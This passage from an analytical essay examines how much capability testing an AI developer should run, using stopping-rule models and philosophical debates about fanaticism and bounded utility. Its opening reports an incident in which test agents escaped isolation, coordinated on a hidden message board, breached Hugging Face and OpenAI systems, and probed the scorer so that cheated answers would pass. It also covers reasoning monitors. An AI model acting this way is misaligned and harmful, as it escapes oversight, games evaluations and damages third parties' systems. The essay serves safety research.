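In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations to learn what its models could do and what safeguards they would need. The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. They got around the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into some of Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems.

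*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been unable to communicate, found one another through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

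The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, which were often unreliable. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but OpenAI's account agrees with the investigators' on the main events.

The damage was far from catastrophic. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. But the incident was expensive. OpenAI paused one stage of training for its latest models and moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. The running example's price of $50,000 per unit of testing does not include such costs.

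The risk of an incident may also grow as testing continues. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Some were probably impossible. The agents that caused most of the trouble had also used an exceptionally large amount of computing to reason about their tasks. A developer who keeps testing for an ability that earlier attempts did not find creates these conditions, even though each clean unit of testing lowers the chance of finding it.

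Keeping the model from the public also did not prevent the attack. The agents mainly responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Withholding a model removes the risks of public use, but the company may still test it or use it internally, and someone may steal it.

Suppose that each unit of testing has a probability h of causing a catastrophe as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. One more unit is worth running only if

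π[S(n) − S(n+1)]L > c + hL

When L is very large, c hardly matters, and the developer should stop once the next unit of testing is less likely to find the capability than to cause a catastrophe. If h, the chance that a unit of testing causes a catastrophe, is one in 100,000, testing should stop by about 46 units on the exponential curve or 90 on the power law, however large L is. If h is more than about one in 1,000, even the first unit is too dangerous. One incident is not enough to estimate h, and most accidents during testing would do much less harm than L.

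Better test design can reduce the risk. OpenAI later found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But such restrictions may hide the ability the test is meant to reveal. Monitoring can avoid this problem. OpenAI estimates that its existing system for monitoring models' reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

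*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) uses a mathematical model of large crowds to study why so many agents joined the attack. In the model, no agent attacks unless the group is confident enough that the scorer checks how agents obtained their answers. This holds whatever the agents are like, which suggests that developers can make tests safer by changing the rules and the agents' surroundings. The model describes the hundreds of agents that followed, but it does not explain how a few agents made the discoveries that enabled the attack. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments, and that researchers doubt better security controls alone will be enough.

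### Comparing tests with other ways to prevent the catastrophe

A developer who takes very large losses seriously should also ask what else the testing budget could do. Suppose that spending $50,000 elsewhere, perhaps on fixing vulnerable software, would reduce the probability of the same catastrophe by one in a million. The developer should then spend the next $50,000 on testing only if

π[S(n) − S(n+1)]L > 0.000001 × L

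L appears on both sides and cancels. Writing δ for the one-in-a-million reduction, the exponential curve gives

n* = (1/λ) ln(πλ/δ) = 10 ln 1,000 ≈ 69

For the power law with a = 1 and s = 10, the answer is 10(√1,000 − 1), or about 306 units. Testing on the exponential curve costs $3.45 million and leaves a residual probability of about 1 in 100,000. Testing on the power law costs $15.3 million and leaves a residual probability of about 1 in 3,200.

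The original rule gives the same stopping points for a $50 billion loss. At that loss, a one-in-a-million reduction in probability is worth $50,000. If the loss is smaller, the other project costs more than it saves, so the developer should ignore it and use the original rule. If the loss is larger, the values of the project and of testing rise at the same rate, so the best amount of testing stays the same.

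This comparison can work even when the expected loss is infinite. A smaller chance of a particular harm is better than a larger chance of the same harm, however large the harm is on average, so the developer only needs to know which use of the money reduces that chance more.

Health services already convert between money and health in a similar way. Jackson and colleagues explain that NICE, the body that advises the UK's health service on which treatments to fund, values a year of life in full health at about £20,000 to £30,000. At that rate, a £1 million study has to produce the equivalent of at least 33 to 50 healthy years to be worthwhile. AI developers have no accepted rate for how much to spend on reducing the probability of a catastrophe.

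The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and a real developer would find it hard to estimate the real one. If $50,000 spent elsewhere reduced the probability by one in 10 million, testing would stop at 92 units on the exponential curve and 990 on the power law. If it reduced the probability by one in 100,000, testing would stop at 46 and 90 units, respectively. A developer who thought those two rates equally likely would use their average, about five in a million, and stop at 53 units on the exponential curve. The rate might also fall as the developer spent more and used up the best opportunities.

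The developer must also be able to move the money to another use. A testing team may have no authority to give its unused budget to another organisation, and specialist staff and computers may be much less useful elsewhere. The law may also require the tests. If the company would keep the $50,000, stopping early does not prevent any other catastrophe, so L does not cancel.

Even if the money can be moved, the comparison determines only how to divide it between testing and other precautions. The decision whether to release the model still depends on the loss, L. After 69 clean units on the exponential curve, withholding is still better if L exceeds about $50 trillion. L would stop mattering to this decision only if the developer could spend the whole value of release on prevention. If every $50,000 reduced the probability of catastrophe by one in a million, $500 million would reduce it by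 one percentage point, enough to offset the risk of releasing the model untested. But much of the value of release may go to users, who will not spend it on preventing catastrophes, and returns would probably fall long before the developer had spent $500 million.

Finally, the two kinds of spending have to prevent comparable catastrophes. If the other project prevents a loss of M instead of L, the stopping point on the exponential curve becomes

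n* = (1/λ) ln(πλL/(δM))

If L is 1,000 times M, testing stops at 138 units, or at 9,990 under the power law. If M is 1,000 times L, the developer should not test at all. The developer therefore needs to know the ratio of L to M rather than the size of L. That ratio may be easier to estimate when both projects protect the same computer networks, but a developer comparing a cyberattack with a pandemic would again have to estimate the extreme tail of each.

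## The case for letting tiny probabilities decide

The repairs so far are meant to stop an extreme loss from settling the decision, either by lowering its probability or by weighing it against other uses of the money. Another response is to let it settle the decision. Fanaticism is the view that any probability, however tiny, can outweigh a sure thing if the stakes are large enough. Few people like this view, but its defenders argue that every alternative is worse.

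### The devil's trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God has given a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years but works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks well worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

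A theory is reckless if it counts the whole series of trades as an improvement. Such a theory implies that for any sure reward and any probability above zero, some larger reward is worth more at that probability, which is almost the same as fanaticism. A theory is timid if it rules out at least one trade, because at some point no increase in the reward can make up for a slight fall in its probability. The only other option is to count every trade as an improvement but not the whole series, which means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

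For testing, the relevant version replaces rewards with harms. A reckless theory then implies that, for any sure harm and any probability above zero, some harm is so bad that facing it at that probability is worse than suffering the sure harm. In the running example, withholding the model costs the developer $500 million for certain. A 99.9% chance of losing $5 billion is clearly worse, and a 99.8% chance of losing $50 billion is worse still. After about 7,600 such steps, the probability has fallen to 0.05%, the risk that remains after 30 clean units of testing, and the loss in dollars is a number with more than 7,600 digits. If every step made things worse, the developer should withhold the model rather than accept that risk.

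This argument shows that some loss is large enough to justify withholding the model, but not how large it has to be. Someone who maximises expected value would already withhold the model if a miss would cost more than about $1 trillion.

Timidity is especially hard to defend when the outcomes are harms. Past some point, a timid developer would accept any further increase in the size of a catastrophe in return for cutting its probability from, say, 1% to 0.999%. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this is extreme risk-seeking about the worst outcomes, where most people would want extra caution.

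They also argue against timidity without relying on the appeal of the devil's offers. Suppose a rescue device has a 10% chance of being switched on, and would then save 1,000 lives. An improved device would save 10,000 when switched on, except that 1% of those times it partly fails and saves only 999. The next version would save 100,000, or 998 if it partly fails. Each version is plainly better than the last, since when switched on it almost always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. After 1,000 improvements, the device saves nobody when it fails, and otherwise saves a vast number. By transitivity, a 9.9% chance of saving that vast number is better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000, and a timid theory has to deny this in some similar cases.

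Even someone who thinks fanaticism is probably wrong may have to act on it. Suppose a developer is unsure which theory of value is right and handles this like any other uncertainty, by taking a weighted average of the theories' utilities. If more harm is worse under every theory, and one of them sets no limit on how bad things can get, the average has no limit either, however little weight that theory has. Beckstead and Thomas accept that one could treat this as an objection to averaging. A developer could instead act on whichever theory seems most likely.

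### Scale, ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

If value has no limit, fanaticism follows directly from maximising expected value. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for it from weaker assumptions, so rejecting expected value maximisation is not enough to avoid it.

Wilkinson gives little weight to the common objection that fanaticism seems absurd, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1 million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. The dangerous capability in the running example also has a 1% chance of being present, and ignoring that chance would plainly be a mistake.

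Wilkinson's first argument is a continuum argument, like the devil's trades. It relies on transitivity and a principle called Minimal Tradeoffs, under which there is some small proportional cut in probability that a large enough increase in value can always make up for. Wilkinson admits that opponents may be willing to reject this principle to avoid fanaticism, and so offers other arguments that they would have to give up more than that.

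Under one of these principles, Scale Independence, multiplying all the values in two options by the same number does not change which option is better. This often fails for money, because an extra dollar matters less to someone rich, but it is much more plausible for moral value, such as the number of identical lives lost. The dollar figures in the next example stand for amounts of moral value.

A developer who rejects fanaticism about harms must have some amount, say $500 million, that it would not pay to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a loss, however large the loss. If it would pay $50,000 to avoid the same chance of some enormous loss, then multiplying both the payment and the loss by 10,000 would change its answer, which violates Scale Independence. If it would not pay even a cent to avoid that chance of any loss, its judgements must change abruptly somewhere between one in a billion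 and certainty. However finely we divide that range, it will contain two neighbouring probabilities for which the developer considers any loss at the lower probability, even the end of the world, no worse than losing a cent at the higher one.

Wilkinson's other arguments concern events that the decision cannot affect. Philosophers have long criticised the view that we should maximise the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, because whether to have a child could then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has a similar consequence.

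The argument uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to meet every standard of outcome, however high or low, and more likely to meet some. Nearly all theories of rational choice imply that people should prefer the dominant option. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) gives an example, adapted here to harms, of how unrelated events can create dominance. A developer can accept 1 unit of harm for certain or take a one in five chance of 1,000 units. The larger harm occurs in one of five equally likely situations, which also differ in how much harm happens elsewhere.

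| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 | Situation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total harm if the developer pays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total harm if it takes the risk | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Neither option dominates if we ignore the harm elsewhere. If we include it, paying leads to a total harm of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and taking the risk leads to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1,000. Each total has the same probability, so paying dominates. The same argument works for much smaller risks if there are enough situations.

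In this example, the harm elsewhere depends on whether the gamble goes badly. Wilkinson uses a result by the philosopher Christian Tarsney to show that dominance can also arise when the two are independent, provided the uncertainty about events elsewhere is wide enough and has heavy enough tails. Someone who rejects fanaticism may therefore refuse to pay when they know what happened in ancient Egypt, but have to pay when they are unsure.

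The last argument concerns the Indus Valley civilisation, a Bronze Age society that historians know less about. Suppose the developer's uncertainty about events there has the right shape, and that years of research could remove it. For now, paying dominates, so the developer prefers to pay. Once the research is finished, the harm there will be a fixed amount, the same for both options, and the developer will no longer prefer to pay. It already knows this will happen whatever the research finds, yet it cannot adopt that judgement now.

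This is a serious problem for any rule about gathering evidence. Every possible finding from the research would lead the developer to drop the option it now considers better. If it would then strictly prefer to take the risk, it should pay today to prevent the research, even though the research is free and has nothing to do with AI. Good's theorem about free evidence would no longer hold. For example, a developer might decide to run another unit of testing, then change its mind after reading a history book, even though it knew beforehand that any history book would have the same effect.

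### Why the same principles also count against fanaticism

In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) shows that the principle behind the Indus Valley argument is a problem for fanatics too. Under this principle, which Russell calls Negative Reflection, if one option is not better than another given any possible answer to a question, then it is not better before anyone knows the answer.

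Together with stochastic dominance, this principle implies that fanaticism is false. Fanaticism implies that some gambles, like Lin's St. Petersburg ticket, are worth more than any prize they can pay. Given two independent gambles of this kind, a fanatic prefers the one with slightly better prizes, but knows that she will prefer the other once she learns which prize the first one pays.

Beckstead and Thomas's own argument about remote events, set in a distant galaxy, has a similar problem. It relies on Separability, which implies that uncertainty about unaffected places should never change which option is better. Russell shows the problem by adapting the construction behind the three AI models described earlier. Lotteries X and Y each offer slightly fewer happy lives than lottery W, with the same probabilities, so Separability implies that two copies of W are better than X and Y together.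 But whatever happens, X and Y together create exactly as many lives as two copies of W.

Fanatics can avoid both contradictions by restricting the principles to cases with finitely many possible outcomes or answers. The restricted principles are consistent with fanaticism and, given some further assumptions, support it. But fanatics lack a good reason for the restriction. If events in a distant galaxy are irrelevant because nobody can affect them, they should be just as irrelevant when there are infinitely many possibilities.

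One of Russell's results is especially relevant to harms. Suppose the utility of n extra happy lives is −2^(−n), which is −1 for no extra lives, −0.5 for one and −0.25 for two. Utility can never rise above zero, so this view is not fanatical about good outcomes. Adding a fixed number of lives to every outcome multiplies every utility by the same factor, so facts about ancient Egypt that are the same in every outcome never change how the options rank.

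Negative values of n represent unhappy lives. Utility falls to −1,024 at ten unhappy lives and to about −1 million at twenty, and it keeps falling without limit. A tiny probability of enough unhappy lives therefore outweighs any sure harm, so in this example caution about gains leads to fanaticism about harms. Russell proves more generally that, given several standard principles, anyone whose rankings do not depend on fixed facts about remote places must be fanatical about good outcomes, about harms or about both.

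Russell leaves open whether fanaticism is true, because the broad principles count against it, narrower versions count in its favour, and every consistent combination has strange consequences. This weakens the claim that orderly reasoning requires fanaticism, since a view that limits how good or bad outcomes can be may satisfy the broad principles better than fanaticism does.

### A vague boundary

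Barrett defends the moderate view that some probabilities are too small to matter, and compares the devil's trades to the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains leaves a single grain, which is not a heap. If the boundary between probabilities that matter and those that do not is vague, no single trade will seem to cross it, even though 50,000 trades together do.

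This explains both why each trade looks attractive and why the whole series looks terrible. A fanatic can explain only the first reaction and has to dismiss the second as a mistake. Barrett also uses Russell's result about Separability to argue that odd dependence on distant galaxies is a problem for fanatics and moderates alike. If fanatics also have to restrict Separability, they can hardly criticize moderates for violating it.

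Barrett's reply to the continuum argument seems right, but it is of limited use to a developer, who has to stop after a specific number of units. If the vague boundary lay somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion, the developer could stop anywhere from roughly 90 to 160 units on the exponential curve. Ignoring small probabilities also has other problems that a vague boundary does not solve.

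### Between fanaticism and its opposite

Testing usually makes a small change to a risk that exists anyway. Like most real decisions, the decision to test more is not a choice between a certain outcome and a tiny probability. If a catastrophe had a 20% chance of happening, one more unit of testing might reduce that to 19.9999%, which is a tiny change, though neither probability is tiny. A developer could therefore ignore one-in-a-million risks and still feel bound to spend almost any amount to reduce a large risk by one in a million.

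To rule this out, anti-fanatics need a stronger rule that a large enough sure gain always beats a small enough change in probability, whatever the outcomes are. Tarsney shows that this rule leads to circular preferences.

In the running example, suppose a developer always prefers saving $50,000 to reducing the probability of a catastrophe by one in a million, however large the loss would be. Imagine a million equally likely situations and a million units of testing, each of which costs $50,000 and would prevent a $50 billion loss in a different situation. The developer skips the units one by one, thinking each time that it has improved its position. By the end it has saved $50 billion, but it will lose $50 billion whichever situation arises, so it is no better off than if it had done all the testing. If each loss were $60 billion, it would be $10 billion worse off.

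An anti-fanatic could accept the circle, arguing that nobody will ever face a million such choices in a row. Tarsney thinks this is too much to accept, so he rejects the rule. He also rejects full fanaticism, because it can lead people like Lin to choose one plan when another available plan is certain to turn out better.

That leaves a rational person free to give extreme outcomes a great deal of weight or much less, and to have no preference between some risky options and some safe ones. On this view, a finite amount of testing can be reasonable, but two developers with the same evidence could stop after very different amounts without either being irrational.

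### What uncertainty about the rest of the world adds

In practice, the range may be narrower than this suggests. Tarsney argues that when people are unsure enough about how well the rest of the world is doing, the option with the higher expected value often stochastically dominates. Everyone who accepts stochastic dominance should then choose that option, whatever their attitude to risk. Uncertainty about unrelated matters such as ancient Egypt, which is awkward for anti-fanatics, therefore gives them a reason to follow expected value in many ordinary decisions.

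Suppose a test costs c and reduces the probability of a very large loss by ε. The developer cares about the total value of everything that happens, and its uncertainty about everything else follows a Cauchy distribution with half its probability within a distance s of the centre. Paying for the test then dominates if the loss is large enough and

s ≥ c/ε

After 30 clean units on the exponential curve, another unit costs $50,000 and reduces the probability of a catastrophe by about 1 in 21,000. Uncertainty about everything else then has to be on a scale of about $1 billion, which is tiny compared with anyone's uncertainty about the world as a whole. After 168 units, another unit reduces the probability by only 1 in 21 billion, so the required scale rises to about $1,000 trillion.

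Such wide uncertainty is plausible if the total includes life on other planets. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that the value of distant events depends roughly on how many planets are inhabited, and that what astronomers know about this supports a suitably heavy-tailed distribution. Someone who doubts this should still give heavy-tailed distributions some weight, and averaging over the possibilities then produces a heavy tail. Tarsney estimates that the argument covers many choices where the probability at stake is at least one in a billion, and probably some where it is much lower. On the exponential curve, the probability at stake in another unit of testing falls below one in a billion after 138 units.

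The shape of the uncertainty matters as well as its width. If it follows a bell curve, accepting a small sure loss to reduce a tiny risk never dominates, however wide the curve is. A bell curve falls so steeply far from its center that even a small sure loss lowers the chance of reaching the very best outcomes by more than a tiny reduction in risk can raise it.

The argument also doesn't apply to a developer that counts only the harm its own model might do, because that developer has no background to be unsure about. Barrett is drawn to a view of this kind, that people should discount tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference. But someone who holds this view will sometimes choose a dominated option, for example by taking a small enough risk in a larger version of the table above.

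### How a fanatic would test

Fanaticism does not by itself require endless testing. A fanatic who maximises expected value and thinks a miss would cost $1 billion stops after 30 units, like anyone else who follows the basic model. Fanatics can also disagree about when to stop. If a miss would cost $1,000 trillion, a fanatic who thinks badness grows in proportion to the loss stops after 168 units on the exponential curve. Someone who thinks badness grows only with the square root of the loss is still a fanatic, because badness has no limit, but stops after about 78 units.

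Testing becomes endless when the fanatic cannot rule out an infinite harm. Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness leads almost inevitably to what they call infinity obsession. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite harm is worse than any certain loss, then the same chance of an infinite harm must be worse too. With one further assumption, a fanatic should always choose the plan with the lowest probability of infinite harm, whatever losses that plan brings.

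One thought experiment about rewards closely resembles capability testing. A distant civilisation is almost certain that it can never achieve anything of infinite value. It can use its resources to build a finite utopia or to keep looking. If its people prefer any chance of infinite value, however small, to any finite good, they will use almost all their resources on the search. Each failure makes them more confident that there is nothing to find, but they never stop because they never become certain. A developer in the same position would keep testing after every clean result, even though each one was reassuring.

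As before, the search can end if testing might itself cause an equally bad catastrophe. If each further unit of testing has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so, a fanatic should stop after 138 units on the exponential curve and 9,990 on the power law with a = 1 and s = 10. If the chance is one in a trillion, the stopping points are 207 and about 316,000. These stopping points are finite, but they depend on a probability that nobody can measure.

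The decision to release the model can be just as sensitive. After 60 clean units on the exponential curve, the chance that the model has the capability is about 1 in 40,000. If withholding the model would increase the chance of an equally bad catastrophe by 1 in 39,000, and the loss is large enough, a fanatic should release it. If the increase were 1 in 41,000, a fanatic should withhold it, even at the cost of the whole $500 million. Barrett thinks it would be suspicious if such risks always cancelled exactly and left the developer to decide on ordinary grounds. A fanatic therefore has to keep looking for the slightest difference between the risks and act on whatever it seems to be.

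## Putting a ceiling on the loss

A ceiling on the loss from a missed capability prevents tiny probabilities from outweighing everything else, which can happen only if outcomes can keep getting worse without limit. It also makes the expected loss finite, however slowly the probability of harm falls as the harm gets larger.

The loss can have a ceiling because there are only finitely many people and a finite amount of property to lose. It can also have one because of how someone values outcomes. On a bounded utility scale, more harm always makes an outcome worse, but by smaller and smaller amounts that never add up to more than a finite limit.

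### A factual limit on harm

Suppose the worst case is the death of everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people. To compare this loss with the cost of testing, the developer needs a price for preventing a death. Economists call this price the value of a statistical life and infer it from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If a million people would each pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Charles Jones writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that US government agencies routinely use figures of about $10 million or more. At $10 million a life, the ceiling on the loss is $82,000 trillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year.

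Under this ceiling, the average St. Petersburg harm is about $27 billion instead of infinite, and testing stops after 63 units on the exponential curve. One more unit of testing now saves a finite amount, which the developer can compare with the unit's $50,000 cost. Good's theorem about free evidence also applies again, because every expected utility is finite.

The next table applies the ceiling to Pareto losses with a minimum of $1 billion. Any loss above the ceiling is counted as equal to it. The last two columns use a ceiling 1,000 times higher to allow for future generations.

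| Distribution of harm | Average loss | Exponential | Power law | Exponential, higher ceiling | Power law, higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.01 | $18 billion | 59 units | 178 units | 61 units | 206 units |
| α = 1 | $19 billion | 60 units | 186 units | 63 units | 219 units |
| α = 0.9 | $53 billion | 70 units | 315 units | 77 units | 468 units |
| α = 0.6 | $3.7 trillion | 112 units | 2,700 units | 140 units | 10,800 units |
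| Every miss kills everyone | $82,000 trillion | 212 units | 405,000 units | 281 units | 12.8 million units |

Without a ceiling, the exponential curve had a stopping point of 76 units for α = 1.01 and none for α = 1. With the ceiling, the stopping points are 59 and 60 units, so the developer no longer has to distinguish between two tails that could not be told apart with any data.

The choice of ceiling matters most in the last row. On the exponential curve, moving from the original ceiling to the higher one raises the cost of testing from $10.6 million to $14 million, a small difference for a large AI company. On the power law, it raises the cost from $20 billion to $640 billion. The dollar value assigned to a life also matters more on the power law. Using $5 million or $15 million instead of $10 million moves the stopping point only to 205 or 216 units on the exponential curve, but to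 about 286,000 or 496,000 units on the power law.

Under the power law, both ceilings in the last row lead to the same decision, because a developer who could safely withhold the model would do that rather than spend $20 billion on testing. The exact ceiling matters again if withholding might itself lead to an equally bad catastrophe.

A factual ceiling works only if the developer is certain of it, because even a tiny chance of a harm with an infinite average makes the expected loss infinite again. The most obvious reason to doubt a ceiling is that the harm could affect future generations. If ten billion people lived in every century for the next billion years, 10^17 lives would be at stake. Testing would then stop after 375 units on the exponential curve, at a cost of $19 million, and after 1.4 billion units on the power law, at a cost of $71 trillion.

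### A limit on how much harm can count

Bounded utility does not depend on facts of this kind. One simple version counts a harm of X as

KX/(K + X)

where K is the limit. If K is $1 trillion, a $1 billion harm counts almost in full, a $1 trillion harm counts as $500 billion, and a $1,000 trillion harm counts as $999 billion. Testing then never exceeds 99 units on the exponential curve or 1,404 on the power law, whatever the developer believes about the tail.

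The formula does not determine K. With a K of $1,000 trillion, the developer would need at most 168 units of testing on the exponential curve and 44,700 on the power law. A developer could pick K to get the amount of testing it wanted.

Weitzman has the same difficulty with the floor that he puts under consumption in his climate model. The floor is a small fraction D of today's level, the equivalent of starvation. He derives D from W, a number similar to the value of a statistical life. Someone who faces a small extra probability q of death would need about Wq of extra consumption to make up for it, with today's consumption equal to 1. If death has a utility of zero, this implies

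D = [1 + (η − 1)W]^(−1/(η−1))

where η again measures aversion to risk. With Weitzman's preferred η of 2, this is simply D = 1/(1 + W).

Studies of ordinary risks suggest that W is about 100, which puts the floor, D, at about 1% of today's consumption. But Weitzman wants W to represent the value of civilisation, or of life on Earth, and thinks it could be much higher. A W of 1,000 would lower the floor to about 0.1%. An extra unit of consumption at the floor is worth D^(−2) times as much as one today, so lowering the floor raises the maximum value of an extra unit from about 10,000 times today's value to about 1 million times.

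Weitzman calls the floor ad hoc and defends it only as better than the alternatives. He hopes to estimate W to within a factor of ten at best, and for any fixed amount of data, the expected value of future consumption grows without limit as W rises. An analyst can therefore get a finite answer, but it may depend mainly on W, whose value nobody knows.

He allows one exception, for risks that can affect only a small part of what a person or society has. Some AI capabilities may pose only this kind of risk. If a capability threatened only one company's network, the developer could set a ceiling on the loss based on what that network controls, but it could not do so for a capability that might help someone start a pandemic.

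### Nordhaus's objections

The economist William Nordhaus criticised Weitzman's theorem in January 2009 and developed his objections in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He rejects the assumption that utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of it hitting the Earth were 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

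Nordhaus also looks for factual limits on warming. Ice cores from Antarctica record carbon dioxide and temperature over 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, the correlation between the two overstates how much warming the gas causes, so it can serve as an upper bound. He concludes that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by no more than about 12°C.

For the economic damage, he examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimates a tail exponent of about 4.2 for falls of more than 15% and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. In his simplified version of the theorem, an exponent of 3 would produce an infinite result only if η were at least 4, which he considers higher than people's normal level of risk aversion.

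This evidence is reassuring about national economic disasters but less informative about a global one, because countries that collapsed after 1950 could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid. The same method is also less reassuring for AI if AI losses resemble cyber losses, whose published exponents are well below 1.

Nordhaus suggests a check, using building codes as an example. Planners might first consider only earthquakes likely to happen once a century, and ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They then repeat the analysis with rarer and stronger earthquakes. If the best distance levels off, they can ignore even rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, no best policy exists.

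A developer could do the same by repeatedly raising the ceiling. With α = 2, the stopping point settles at 37 units on the exponential curve. With α = 1, the stopping point is 60 units for a ceiling of $82,000 trillion, 63 for a ceiling a thousand times as high, and 65 for one a million times as high. It never settles, but it rises so slowly that the developer could reasonably choose a high ceiling and stop there. On the power law, if every miss reaches the ceiling, each increase matters far more.

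### Weitzman's reply

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answers the original version of these objections. He agrees that society would not pay an infinite amount to prevent a climate catastrophe, and that economists can easily remove the infinity by changing the utility function, cutting off the distribution or choosing a different prior. But the amount worth paying would then depend heavily on obscure details of how they did it.

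He also doubts that a limit on warming would limit the damage enough to help. Even if physics ruled out extreme temperatures, the temperatures still possible could threaten civilisation, so the limit on the loss would still be very large.

When two experts seem equally credible but only one expects a heavy tail, Weitzman thinks policy should lean towards the one who does. He compares the choice to buying fire insurance. If one adviser says a house needs full cover and another says such houses hardly ever burn down, the owner should not decide by tossing a coin.

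The running example supports Weitzman's warning, though the warning matters only when extra effort reduces the risk slowly. Suppose a developer thinks the two ceilings in the table are equally likely and that every miss would reach the ceiling. The average loss is about 500 times the lower ceiling, so testing stops after 274 units on the exponential curve and about 9.1 million on the power law. Both stopping points are much closer to those for the higher ceiling than to those for the lower one. On the exponential curve, however, following the more worried expert costs only a few million dollars more, so the disagreement is hardly worth settling.

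He advises analysts to keep using cost-benefit analysis, but to try many assumptions about extreme outcomes and tell policymakers when the results depend on them. A developer who followed this advice would publish a range of stopping points, with the ceiling and detection curve used to calculate each one.

### The value of life in models of AI risk

Bounded utility also limits how good an outcome can be, which can greatly change how much risk seems acceptable. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year of use but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, and so has no upper limit, the best plan is to use the AI for 40 years. This makes people 55 times richer if they survive, but carries a one in three chance of extinction. With a bounded utility function (η = 2), the best plan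 is to stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk of extinction is about 4%.

In a second model, the AI brings infinite consumption at once but carries a one-time risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking. With bounded utility, the highest acceptable risk is 7.1% when η is 2 and 2.6% when η is 3. Capping the value of release in this way would prevent a developer from using it to justify almost any danger.

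But Jones limits only how good one year of one person's life can be, so the total over all people and years can still grow. With less discounting of the future, extinction destroys more value, and the acceptable risk falls towards zero. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises, to 30% when η is 2 and to more than 90% with very little discounting. The limit on the value of consumption does not make longer lives less important, because they offset the deaths from extinction directly.

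The 2025 paper takes the development of AI as given and asks how much a country should spend on making extinction less likely. With x for spending, the risk is

δ0[(1 − φ) + φ exp(−kx)]

Here δ0 is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and k measures how well the spending works. This formula has the same shape as the exponential detection curve with a floor. As in the basic model, the country should keep spending until another dollar would be worth as much to people now as the risk reduction it buys.

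In the baseline case, the chance of extinction without spending, δ0, is 1%. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values lives at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction.

| Change to the baseline | Best annual spending, as a share of GDP |
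|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |
| Spending could remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |

In Jones's model, halving the value of a life almost halves the spending, whereas halving the stakes in the running example removed only 7 of 212 units of testing. Reducing the risk in Jones's model is so expensive that even the best plan removes only two-thirds of the removable risk. The developer in the running example goes much further along the curve, to a point where a few more units of testing make up for a large change in the stakes.

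How well the spending works matters as much as the value of a life. Across 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them, mostly where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages cover every way of reducing the risk, and Jones does not estimate how much should go to capability testing. The model also has no option to stop developing AI, so Jones has not shown that the remaining 0.67% risk is worth taking.

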